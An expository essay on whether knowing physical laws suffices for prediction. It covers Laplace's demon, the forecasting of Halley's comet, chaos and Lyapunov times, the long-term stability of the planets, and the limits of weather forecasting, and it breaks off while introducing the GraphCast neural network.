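# Whether Knowing the Rules Is Enough to Forecast the Outcome, and What More Understanding Requires

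## Laws, starting states and forecasts

Prediction and understanding are two of the main aims of science, and people often achieve one without the other. A meteorologist can write down the equations for moving air and still have no idea whether it will rain in Lisbon six weeks from now. A harbour master with a tide table can know when the water will be high without knowing that the Moon has anything to do with it. Physicists, philosophers of science, weather forecasters and computer scientists have each studied parts of this problem, mostly in their own vocabularies.

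### The parts of a forecast

To forecast the motion of Halley's comet, which returns to the inner solar system about every 75 years, an astronomer needs its *state* and a *dynamical law*. The state is the full set of values that, together with the law, fixes what a system does next. For a comet moving among planets whose own motions are known, that means three numbers for position and three for velocity. Position alone is not enough, because two comets at the same point but moving in different directions will follow different paths. The dynamical law is a rule that determines the state at a later time from the state now. Here it is Newton's law of gravitation, under which each body pulls the comet towards itself with an acceleration of Gm/d², where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the body and d is its distance from the comet.

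Pérez-Hernández and Benet (2019), in *On the dynamics of Comet 1P/Halley*, wrote this problem out in full for a computer. Their model has ten bodies that pull (the Sun, the eight planets and the Moon) and a comet too light to pull back, so the state of the whole comes to 66 numbers. Their *initial condition*, the state from which a forecast starts, was the set of positions and velocities for 17 February 1994. From there the computation goes in small steps. The velocities give the rate at which the positions are changing, and the law gives, from the positions, the rate at which the velocities are changing. The computer uses both to find the state a short time later, then starts again from the new state. The sequence of states is the *trajectory*, or path. (Working programs take each step more carefully than this; Pérez-Hernández and Benet used polynomials of order 28.)

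A forecast can take two forms. A *point forecast* names one outcome, such as the comet reaching perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, on 15 April. A *probabilistic forecast* assigns probabilities to several outcomes, as when a weather service gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

### Laplace's intellect and what it needs

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known description of a perfect forecaster in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the "respective situation" of everything at one instant, and is powerful enough to work out what follows. It would see the whole future as plainly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

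The sentence sets three separate requirements: the intellect must know the laws, know the exact state, and be able to calculate. The state, which Laplace calls the "situation", has to include velocities as well as positions, or the argument fails.

A forecaster needs the laws, the starting state and the ability to calculate the outcome, and can fail for lack of any one of them. Ordinary mechanics covers a coin toss, and a computer can handle the arithmetic, but the people watching do not know the speed and spin with which the coin left the thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points to experiments in which the coin does the same thing every time when the starting conditions are precisely controlled and nothing interferes. The calculation can also be out of reach. According to the same entry, mathematical work of the last two centuries makes it hopeless for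 any finite intelligence to compute the actual future of a world like ours, or for an infinite intelligence that is part of that world.

Laplace's intellect forecasts the entire universe, so nothing outside can disturb what it forecasts. Every actual forecaster forecasts only part of the universe, which adds a fourth requirement that either nothing from outside disturbs that part or the forecaster knows about whatever does. In the encyclopedia's example, a stargazer named Mary stays outdoors a little longer because the light of Sirius has caught her eye. A complete inventory of the solar system one month earlier would not have included that light, which was still on its way. To determine what happens here a month ahead, one would need to know the state of everything within a light-month. In Laplace's day, nobody knew of any limit on how fast an influence could travel, so the inventory would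 have had to cover all of space. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whom the entry cites, argues that even a description of the whole world needs the clause "and nothing else" to rule out anything the description omits.

Laplace did not think that people could ever meet these requirements. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he had described. The passage comes near the front of a book about probability and explains why people need probability at all. For Laplace, a probability depends partly on what someone knows and partly on what they don't. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows only this should give a ball drawn from C one chance in three of being black. Someone who also knows that A holds white balls should say one in two, and someone who knows that both A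 and B hold white balls can be certain that the ball from C is black. The urns are the same in all three cases. A probabilistic forecast therefore depends on the forecaster's information as well as on the system, so two good forecasts of the same event can disagree.

### The return of a comet

Astronomers have met all four requirements for Halley's comet well enough for their forecasts to be worth taking seriously. Marsden's *Comet Halley and History* records that Edmond Halley used Newton's methods to work out the orbits of 24 comets, and in 1705 proposed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single object, due back around 1758. Halley also wrongly identified the comet of 1532 with that of 1661, and the comet of 1106 with that of 1680. He relied on the same law in all three cases, so knowing it was not enough to prevent mistakes about which comet was which.

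The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut then set out to find the date. With Joseph Lalande and Hortense Lepaute, Clairaut worked through the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet step by step, from morning till night for six months, and in November 1758 announced a perihelion of 15 April 1759. A farmer near Dresden, Johann Palitzsch, spotted the comet on Christmas Day. It passed perihelion on 13 March, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. So the forecast was 33 days out, over an interval of more than 76 years, or a little over a tenth of one per cent. (Laplace tells the story more kindly, with a forecast for early April that observation "actually verified".)

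Going through the requirements shows where those 33 days might have come from. The calculation was approximate, and Clairaut had warned that the small quantities left out might shift the date by a month. It was also nearly too late, since the three of them finished only about six weeks before Palitzsch saw the comet. Some outside influences were missing too, because Uranus and Neptune were pulling on the comet and nobody had discovered either planet.

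Later forecasts were much better, but the best prediction for 1835 was still four days too early and the best for 1910 about three days too early. In 1967 H. F. Michielsen, checking older work with a high-speed computer, found that the calculations needed a correction of about four days at every passage. Such a regular error pointed to a fault in the law as astronomers had been applying it, rather than in their data or arithmetic. They had accounted for gravity but not for another force acting on the comet. Yeomans explains in *Cometary Orbital Dynamics and Astrometry* that ice on a comet vaporises near the Sun, and the escaping gas pushes the comet like a small rocket. Allowing for this effect, astronomers forecast the next perihelion for 9 February 1986, and Yeomans put the uncertainty at a quarter of a day.

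The quarter-day margin matters as much as the date, because it lets readers know in advance which results would count against the forecast. Clairaut gave a single date with an informal warning that it could be off, so a reader in 1758 had no good way to tell whether a comet in March would count for or against the theory.

### Determinism is not predictability

Laplace concluded from the comet's story that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them lies in our ignorance. This may be true, but nobody can forecast the molecule's path. *Determinism* means that the law and the present state allow only one future, whereas *predictability* is the degree to which a forecaster with given data and computing power can say what will happen.

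Determinism belongs to the system and its law, and a system either has it or does not. Predictability depends on the forecaster as well, and there can be more or less of it. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, goes so far as to say that determinism in Laplace's sense has no real content, since no observation could verify or refute it, whereas one can examine predictability phenomenon by phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for human beings and other finite forecasters the two are not logically connected at all. (For Laplace's intellect they are connected. Give a forecaster the law, the exact state and unlimited power to calculate, and determinism does deliver the future.)

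A deterministic system can be unpredictable in practice. If a ball rolls without friction on a billiard table with a round post fixed in the middle, its starting position and direction determine its whole path. If a second ball starts in a very slightly different direction, the straight sides of the table do little to separate the two paths, but each bounce off the curved post widens the difference, and after several of these bounces the paths no longer resemble each other. This is *chaos*, bounded deterministic behaviour in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average. A player who can measure the first shot only roughly cannot predict where the ball will be a minute later.

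The ball's motion on the same table can look random or lawful depending on how closely one watches. If an observer notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table holds the ball, the record will look random, but the law begins to show if they note every tenth of a second which two-centimetre square holds it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from theorems of this general kind that for some processes no amount of observation could decide between a deterministic description and a random one. John Winnie disputed this conclusion, with some reason, since an observer who is free to look more closely can get more evidence than the coarse record provides.

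A chaotic system can still be predictable over some timespans. The orbit of Halley's comet, for example, is chaotic. Published estimates of how long a small error in its position takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 range from 34 years to the 562 years that Pérez-Hernández and Benet found. Even at the fastest of these rates, an error of 150 kilometres would grow to only about 1,400 kilometres over one 75-year orbit, which is tiny on the scale of the solar system.

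The decay of a large radioactive sample can be forecast accurately without knowing when any particular atom will decay. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the state of an unstable atom fixes when it will decay. It has a certain chance of decaying in the next hour, and if it survives, it has the same chance in the hour after. Over one half-life each atom has an even chance of surviving, so about half of them do, and about half of those survive the next. With 100 atoms, the number left after one half-life will typically differ from 50 by about five, an error of 10 per cent. But the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of atoms, and with 10²⁰ of them (a few hundredths of a gram of uranium) it is about one part in ten billion, an accuracy few forecasts match.

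Some physicists prefer David Bohm's version of quantum theory, in which particles follow definite paths under a deterministic law. If they are right, the time of every decay is fixed in advance. The forecast for the sample would still be the same, which suggests that it doesn't depend on whether decay is deterministic.

It is not obvious that Newton's mechanics is deterministic. Van Strien (2014), in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism*, argues that Laplace never proved it and could not have, because the proof needs a theorem about when an equation of motion has exactly one solution, and that theorem came later. Laplace relied instead on philosophical principles, above all that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, which he invokes in the *Essay* just before introducing the intellect. The later theorem also has conditions that a law can fail to meet. In the best-known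 disputed case, Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a point mass at rest on the exact top of a frictionless dome of a special shape. Newton's second law allows the mass to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment, in any direction, and gives no probability for when it will slide. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, argues that whether Newtonian physics is indeterministic depends on what one takes Newtonian mechanics to be. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, proved that a rigid sphere of any nonzero radius, starting from exact rest on top of such a dome, can never start moving by itself.

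Forecasts of the systems people want to predict, such as weather, epidemics or the orbits of comets, fail because of problems with the laws, the starting state, the calculation or outside influences, not because of the problem the dome raises. The first question is which of these problems spoils forecasts in which systems, and how soon. The second is what a person who understands a phenomenon has beyond its rules. This question would remain even if forecasts never failed, because someone who had the rules and could run them would have every forecast and might still not understand the phenomenon.

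## Small measurement errors in chaotic systems

Of the four things a forecaster needs, only an exact starting state is never available, because every instrument has limited precision. Often this does little harm. If an astronomer has the orbital period of a lone planet slightly wrong, the forecast drifts by the same small amount each orbit, so halving the error in the period doubles the time for which the forecast is good enough. In a chaotic system, the error multiplies over time, so halving the initial error extends the useful forecast very little.

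### How fast an error grows

For a system to be chaotic, its behaviour has to be bounded as well as show exponential separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Two slightly different starting numbers move apart exponentially, but the numbers grow just as fast, so a forecast that starts 1 per cent out is still 1 per cent out a hundred steps later. If the values have to stay between fixed limits, they can't grow along with the error, and the error ends up as large as the whole range.

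The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A small starting error δ₀ grows after a time t to roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. (The range of 34 to 562 years for Halley's comet is a range of Lyapunov times.) Now let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can put up with. The forecast fails at the time T when δ(T) = Δ, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

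T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is about the typical distance between two random states, T is the *forecast horizon*, the lead time after which a forecast is no better than quoting long-run averages.

T depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so greater precision extends it only a little. Each tenfold improvement in the measurement adds 2.3 Lyapunov times. In *The simplest complexity*, a history of the three-body problem, Kol (2025) states the general rule that multiplying the precision only adds a constant to the time.

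### A one-line example

A simple chaotic system repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). This rule is the system's complete law, and nothing outside can disturb it. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, 0.0879, 0.3208. Each step multiplies the size of a small error in x by |4 − 8x|, the absolute value of the curve's slope at that point.

| Value of x | Growth of the error in the next step | Total growth so far |
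|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 | 1.60 | 1.6 |
| 0.8400 | 2.72 | 4.4 |
| 0.5376 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 0.9943 | 3.95 | 5.2 |
| 0.0225 | 3.82 | 19.8 |
| 0.0879 | 3.30 | 65.2 |

Six doublings would give a factor of 64. The match is this close because the sequence happens to be back near where it began, but the error doubles once per step on average for almost every starting value. This is because if x = sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

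With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 17 steps for a starting error of 10⁻⁶ and about 37 for an error of 10⁻¹². Each millionfold improvement in measurement adds about 20 steps. The formula is only a guide to any single case. For example, the sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.300001 first differ by more than 0.1 at step 18.

### From Poincaré to Lorenz

In 1885 King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway announced a mathematical competition whose first question asked for series giving the positions of any number of bodies moving under gravity. Henri Poincaré studied a simplified case with three bodies, in which two circle each other and the third is too light to disturb them. According to Kol, Poincaré started with a repeating orbit and asked what happens to a body displaced slightly from it. Each time around, the displacement is multiplied by certain factors, some of which are larger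 than one, so it grows exponentially. Poincaré won the prize, then found that his essay needed a substantial revision, which he submitted in January 1890.

Few people followed this up. James Clerk Maxwell had already described systems in which nearly identical causes have very different effects, but he mostly expected to find them in systems with a great many variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard still argued in 1922 that such sensitivity was a sign of an incorrect model.

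The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1961. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, explains that Lorenz wanted to test a popular claim that statistical forecasting could do as well as solving the equations of motion. A fair test required equations whose solutions never repeat, because statistics can easily predict a series that repeats, and he settled on a set of twelve. To look more closely at one solution, he stopped the computer, typed in a row of twelve numbers from an earlier printout, and went for coffee.

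When Lorenz came back about an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather. The new run agreed with the old one for the first few steps, then drifted until the two differed as much as two states picked at random. He suspected a fault in the machine, which often had them, but the cause was that the computer stored six decimal places and printed only three. *The butterfly that broke the forecast* (2026) reports that one of the numbers was 0.506127 in memory and 0.506 on paper, a difference of about one part in 4,000.

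Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used a smaller system, three equations for a fluid heated from below, and gave a general argument for why small differences grow. A trajectory confined to a limited region must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier path closely, and the motion would nearly repeat. So if the motion never settles into repeating itself, small differences cannot stay small.

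Lorenz also noticed that the height of each peak in one of the three variables almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below a half, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Under this rule, a small error grows by a factor of 2ᵏ after k peaks. The rule is the map x → 4x(1 − x) again, written in terms of a rescaled angle instead of x.

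Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast the weather in the sufficiently distant future unless present conditions were known exactly. He could not say how distant that was, and thought it might conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries".

### The planets

Newton wondered whether the planets' small pulls on one another might build up and eventually wreck the solar system. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reviews three centuries of attempts to settle this, including the 1989 calculation in which Laskar found that the inner planets move chaotically. Computers of the time were too slow to follow each planet through every revolution, so Laskar averaged over the revolutions and tracked the slow changes in the orbits themselves. The equations had 153,824 terms but allowed steps of 500 years. The Lyapunov time was about five million years. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed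 the result in 1992 without the averaging.

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Astronomers can therefore compute precise positions for a few tens of millions of years, but beyond 100 million they have practically no idea where on its orbit the Earth will be. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely, to within 15 thousandths of a millimetre, would extend the forecast by about 60 million years.

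Since one computed path means little beyond that point, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 of them in 2008 and 2009. Each run covered five billion years and began from a slightly different state that fitted what astronomers knew. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) lists nine collisions between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun. The 1 per cent is a probability of the kind Laplace had in mind, because the law gives the planets a single future but nobody can measure their present positions well enough to tell whether Mercury's orbit will become that elongated.

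In one run Mars's orbit stretched as well, and the whole inner solar system became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Slight variations on that run produced collisions between the Earth and Mars, and between the Earth and Venus. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) casts some doubt on these results. In its 1,600 runs, which shifted Mercury's starting position by 1.75 millimetres from one run to the next, the Earth's orbit never became unstable. The paper also suggests that the earlier disruptions may have come from a computation too coarse to follow Mercury's closest approaches.

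All of these runs leave out the rest of the galaxy. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) added randomly chosen passing stars to a thousand simulated solar systems, and did further sets of runs for the rare close encounters. The stars raised the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50 to 80 per cent, and gave the Earth about a 0.2 per cent chance of colliding with another planet or being ejected. Pluto was completely stable without the stars, but had a 5 per cent chance of instability with them. Even a forecaster with perfect data on the planets would have missed these effects by leaving out the stars.

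### Pinball

A round obstacle quickly separates nearby paths, as the post on the billiard table did. Heninger (2023) calculated the rate of separation in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence. The calculation uses an idealised pinball table, flat and frictionless, with three round disks of radius R = 2 cm set L = 5 cm apart.

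Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so when the balls reach the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which with these measurements is 5d. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, then grows to at least 2.4 centimetres, so one ball could be heading for the centre of the next disk while the other misses it.

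Heninger argues that no amount of intelligence would overcome this. The geometry is easy to do with a ruler and compass, but the forecaster doesn't know the starting position to enough decimal places, and more thinking can't supply them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more broadly against assuming that a superintelligence, an AI with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, would have practically unbounded powers.

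The calculation is sound, but Heninger uses Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to rule out anything finer than atomic precision, and that argument is weak. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for an object that heavy the principle allows a position far more precise than the width of an atom. The jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks is a more plausible obstacle. Even so, finer precision would change the conclusion little, because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. An error of 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than the width of an atom, would still reach two centimetres in 22 bounces.

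Below the ceiling, ingenuity can extend the forecast. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces, and atomic precision would extend that roughly fourfold. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply, objects that arguments of this type prove too much, since they would apply equally to humans, who manage to carry out plans in a chaotic world. Heninger describes, for example, how professional players keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores well and brings it straight back. The calculation therefore limits how well anyone can predict a ball among the disks much more than it limits how well someone can play.

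### Does chaos make prediction impossible?

Chaos does not rule out long forecasts, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be tens of millions of years ahead. But the horizon formula can mislead, because λ is the average rate at which errors grow, and a particular forecast may last much longer or shorter than the formula predicts. In the map x → 4x(1 − x), a step shrinks small errors whenever x lies between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens about one time in six. The starting point also matters: an error of one millionth takes 18 steps to pass 0.1 when x starts at 0.3, but only 13 when it starts at 0.0001.

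In chaotic physical models, small errors don't always grow at the same rate. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, points out that errors shrink for a while in some regions of Lorenz's three-equation model, and that a positive Lyapunov exponent doesn't guarantee growth over any finite period because it is an average growth rate over infinite time. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, report that the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold, varies widely for the inner planets. Across futures computed over five billion years from almost the same starting state, it is most often near four million years, but it exceeds ten million in about one future in a hundred.

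Some features of a system also stay predictable for much longer than others. An error can point in many independent directions, each with its own Lyapunov exponent, and Mogavero and colleagues computed all the exponents for a simplified model of the inner planets. The slowest of the growing errors takes about 500 million years to increase by a factor of 2.7, a hundred times longer than the fastest. The slow directions involve quantities that the strongest interactions between the planets leave almost unchanged, and these near-constants seem to keep the orbits from wandering. This helps explain how the inner planets can have a Lyapunov time of five million years and still probably survive for five billion. In all 1,600 runs of *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, the size, shape and tilt of the Earth's orbit stayed within narrow bands long after the Earth's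 position on that orbit had become unpredictable.

Philosophers have asked whether chaos brings any kind of unpredictability that other deterministic systems lack. Werndl thinks the usual answers are wrong. One is that errors grow exponentially, but they also do so when a number is repeatedly multiplied by 1.1, which isn't chaotic. Another is that in a chaotic system no starting accuracy, however fine, keeps a forecast good forever. The same is true of the lone planet whose period the astronomer has slightly wrong, since it will eventually be on the opposite side of its star from where the astronomer expects it.

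Werndl's own proposal starts from *mixing*. A system is mixing if any bundle of starting states, however small, eventually spreads evenly through all the available states, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. In such a system, information about the sufficiently distant past makes almost no difference to the probability of anything now. Suppose someone knows that x lay between 0.3 and 0.300001. Ten steps later, they still know x to within about a thousandth. After forty steps, the map has stretched and folded that interval across the whole range several hundred thousand times, and the chance that x is below 0.5 is almost exactly one half, as it would be for someone who had never measured x. The lone planet's motion is not mixing, because a measurement of the size of its orbit stays useful for ever.

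This captures something the exponent misses, but it depends on accepting mixing as the definition of chaos. Some mixing systems have no positive Lyapunov exponent, so they would not count as chaotic under the definition used above. It also doesn't specify a timescale, which a forecaster needs. "Sufficiently distant" means a few dozen steps for the map and could mean many millions of years for planets. Lorenz suggested measuring the timescale directly for any model by running it twice from nearly identical states and seeing when the two runs diverge.

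In theory, forecasts for the map, the three equations and the planets can reach as far ahead as anyone likes if the starting error is small enough. Emanuel warns that this may not hold for flows with motion on many scales at once, such as the atmosphere.

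## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

The atmosphere moves on many scales at once. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds a few kilometres wide, and each cloud contains whirls of air, or *eddies*, of every size down to a few millimetres. Lorenz's three equations of 1963 leave out this range of scales. In 1969 he studied flows that include it and reached the stronger conclusion that there may be a limit to how far ahead they can be forecast, which no improvement in the starting measurements can extend, short of making them perfect.

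This is the *butterfly effect* in the strict sense: error growth that speeds up as the initial error shrinks, so that better measurement cannot push the horizon past a finite limit. Most people use the phrase for ordinary chaos. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, traces it to a talk of 1972 in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, and points out that the talk was an informal account of the 1969 work. (The idea of the insect is older. Durran, Weyn and Gingrich (2017), in *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth*, mention a book review of 1898 in which W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper in Montana might turn a storm from Philadelphia to New York.)

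### Why smaller errors buy so little time

Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. In the 1972 talk, Lorenz put the doubling time at about three days for errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems, less for the clouds inside them, and less again for the eddies inside the clouds. Suppose weather stations could measure every motion larger than a kilometre perfectly but missed everything smaller. Before long, the forecast of the one-kilometre eddies would be no better than a guess. Those eddies affect the two-kilometre ones, so the forecast of those would fail next, and the error would spread to larger and larger motions until it reached the low-pressure systems.

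Each step of the climb takes roughly one *turnover time*, the time an eddy needs to go round once. For an eddy of size ℓ whose air moves at speed u, that is about ℓ/u. In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones and transfer their energy to them at a steady rate. The energy per kilogram is proportional to u², and an eddy transfers it in about one turnover time, so the rate is about u³/ℓ. If this rate is the same at every size, u is proportional to ℓ^(1/3) and the turnover time to ℓ^(2/3), so an eddy one-eighth the size moves half as fast and turns over in a quarter of the time.

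Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts at an extremely small scale reaches them after

T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

The first ten terms already add up to 2.68. If the largest eddies are 1,000 kilometres across, ten halvings bring the size down to about one kilometre. Measuring everything smaller than that would extend the forecast by less than 0.03 of a turnover time, or about 40 minutes if the largest eddies turn over in a day. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

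Palmer applies the same argument to computers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose a model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, and a bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly included scale grow twice as fast, the horizon extends from 7 days to 10.5, then to 12.25 with the next halving, and never passes 14. Palmer's factor of a half is a simplification. With a factor of 0.63, the limit would be about 19 days.

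The argument depends on the flow's *energy spectrum*, which is how its energy of motion is divided among eddies of different sizes. The spectrum is written E(k), where the wavenumber k is larger for smaller eddies. Durran and colleagues give the turnover time as k^(−3/2) E^(−1/2). The steady transfer of energy to smaller eddies described above corresponds to a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3). In a steeper spectrum, the small eddies have less energy and turn over more slowly.

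| Energy spectrum | Time added by each halving, relative to the one before | Limit, in turnover times of the largest eddies |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| k^(−7/3) | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| k^(−3) | 1 | none |

With a k^(−3) spectrum, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each halving of the smallest scale measured extends the forecast by the same amount. A forecaster could then predict the weather for any future date by measuring finely enough.

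In a fuller calculation, Lorenz divided a two-dimensional flow into scales, each half the size of the one before, worked out how error at each scale affects error at the others, and noted when each scale's error stopped growing. He found that motions the size of a cumulus cloud could be predicted about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead, and the very largest motions a few weeks ahead. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) puts his overall limit at slightly over two weeks. Lorenz never ran the k^(−3) case, but inferred from the other two cases that it would have no limit.

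When Leung and colleagues ran it, each halving still added slightly less time than the one before. In Lorenz's model the added time fell by about 3 per cent per halving, which would put the limit at some 29 turnover times. In direct simulations of a two-dimensional flow it fell by about 15 per cent, which would put the limit at six or seven. So the k^(−3) spectrum is near the boundary between the two kinds of flow, and which side it falls on depends on small details of the calculation.

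### Objections to the limit

Lorenz combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a spectrum that such a flow doesn't normally have at the scale of weather systems. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this the primary objection to the model. Their calculations weaken the objection, because they found that the slope of the spectrum matters much more than which equations produce it.

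The spectrum of the real atmosphere is close to k^(−3) for motions larger than about 400 kilometres and close to k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. In a doctoral thesis on flows with this mixed spectrum, Leung found that the steeper k^(−3) part suppresses fast error growth well into the range of smaller motions. The fast growth that Lorenz described may appear only when global models start to resolve motions of a few kilometres.

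This also appears to contradict a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. For the two-dimensional version, mathematicians have proved that a small enough starting error keeps a forecast good for any chosen length of time. The proof guarantees that the later error is at most some multiple of the starting error. Leung and colleagues show that when the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), this multiple keeps growing as a model includes smaller and smaller eddies. It stops growing only when the eddies are so small that the fluid's viscosity smooths them away. A forecaster who could measure the whole atmosphere more finely than that could keep extending the forecast by reducing the starting error, as in ordinary chaos. In air that scale is around a millimetre, so the theorem doesn't help with practical forecasting.

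Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved whether the limit follows from the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin conclude only that the effect occurs intermittently, for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scale at which viscosity dominates.

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, deny that a butterfly could cause a tornado, because friction between molecules would turn the flap's tiny motion into heat before it could grow. Palmer (2024), in a reply with the same title, calls their model plausible but unproven and cites recent work on *spontaneous stochasticity*, the modern form of Lorenz's idea. In spontaneous stochasticity, the possible outcomes of a turbulent flow with a very slight random disturbance stay spread out, instead of narrowing to one, as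 both the disturbance and the viscosity are made smaller and smaller. A deterministic law then behaves in the limit like a random one. Norton's dome is a simple case of this, because the time the mass takes to slide off does not grow indefinitely as the nudge shrinks. According to Palmer, the work suggests that large-scale winds may be sensitive within a finite time to the motions of individual molecules, and they would then be sensitive to very small motions even if a butterfly's flap dies out.

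In simulated thunderstorms, reducing the initial differences brings diminishing returns. Durran and colleagues ran sets of simulations that differed only in small variations in the moisture near the ground, and measured how long the storms took to reach a given level of disagreement. With the original variations, the storms took 290 minutes. Making the variations one-fifth as large added 50 minutes, and another fivefold reduction added only 20.

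Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest from the same simulations that errors in the large-scale flow, rather than disturbances as small as a butterfly's, often limit forecasts of individual storms in practice. Some of the simulated storms began with moisture variations 8 kilometres across and others with variations 128 kilometres across. After five hours the level of disagreement was the same, because the larger errors had quickly spread down to the small scales and then grown back up as though they had started there. Similarly, in Lorenz's model, a 1 per cent error in the winds at the largest scale does about as much harm as a complete error at a scale of 38 metres. No weather service measures the large-scale winds much more accurately than that. Present forecasts therefore fall short of the limit set by Lorenz's argument for more ordinary reasons.

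### Where the two weeks come from

Lorenz (1982) observed that most estimates of how far ahead the weather can be forecast come from pairs of model runs with similar starting conditions. The well-known two-week limit predates his 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated the limit from that rate.

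Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, combined the two lines of reasoning. Errors in motions too small to observe grow to full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have produced errors in the large-scale weather of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These errors then double every three days "just as if they had been present initially". At that rate, a one-degree error would take nine days to reach eight degrees, and it takes longer in practice because growth slows as errors become large. Lorenz concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather have an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

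The best modern support comes from simulations with much more detailed models. Vonich and Hakim cite Zhang and colleagues (2019) as finding that reducing errors in the starting conditions to one-tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, with models detailed enough to represent individual storm clouds, errors stopped growing at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. These figures are averages, and Palmer notes that the atmosphere is easier to forecast from some states than from others. Forecasters can tell which by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions or models, and seeing how quickly the forecasts diverge.

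All of these estimates come from models, and a model's errors may grow faster or slower than those of the real atmosphere.

### Thirty days in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tried a different approach, using GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained to forecast the weather. It learned from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart, GraphCast predicts the state six hours after the second. Repeating this step with its own predictions as input extends the forecast to any length.

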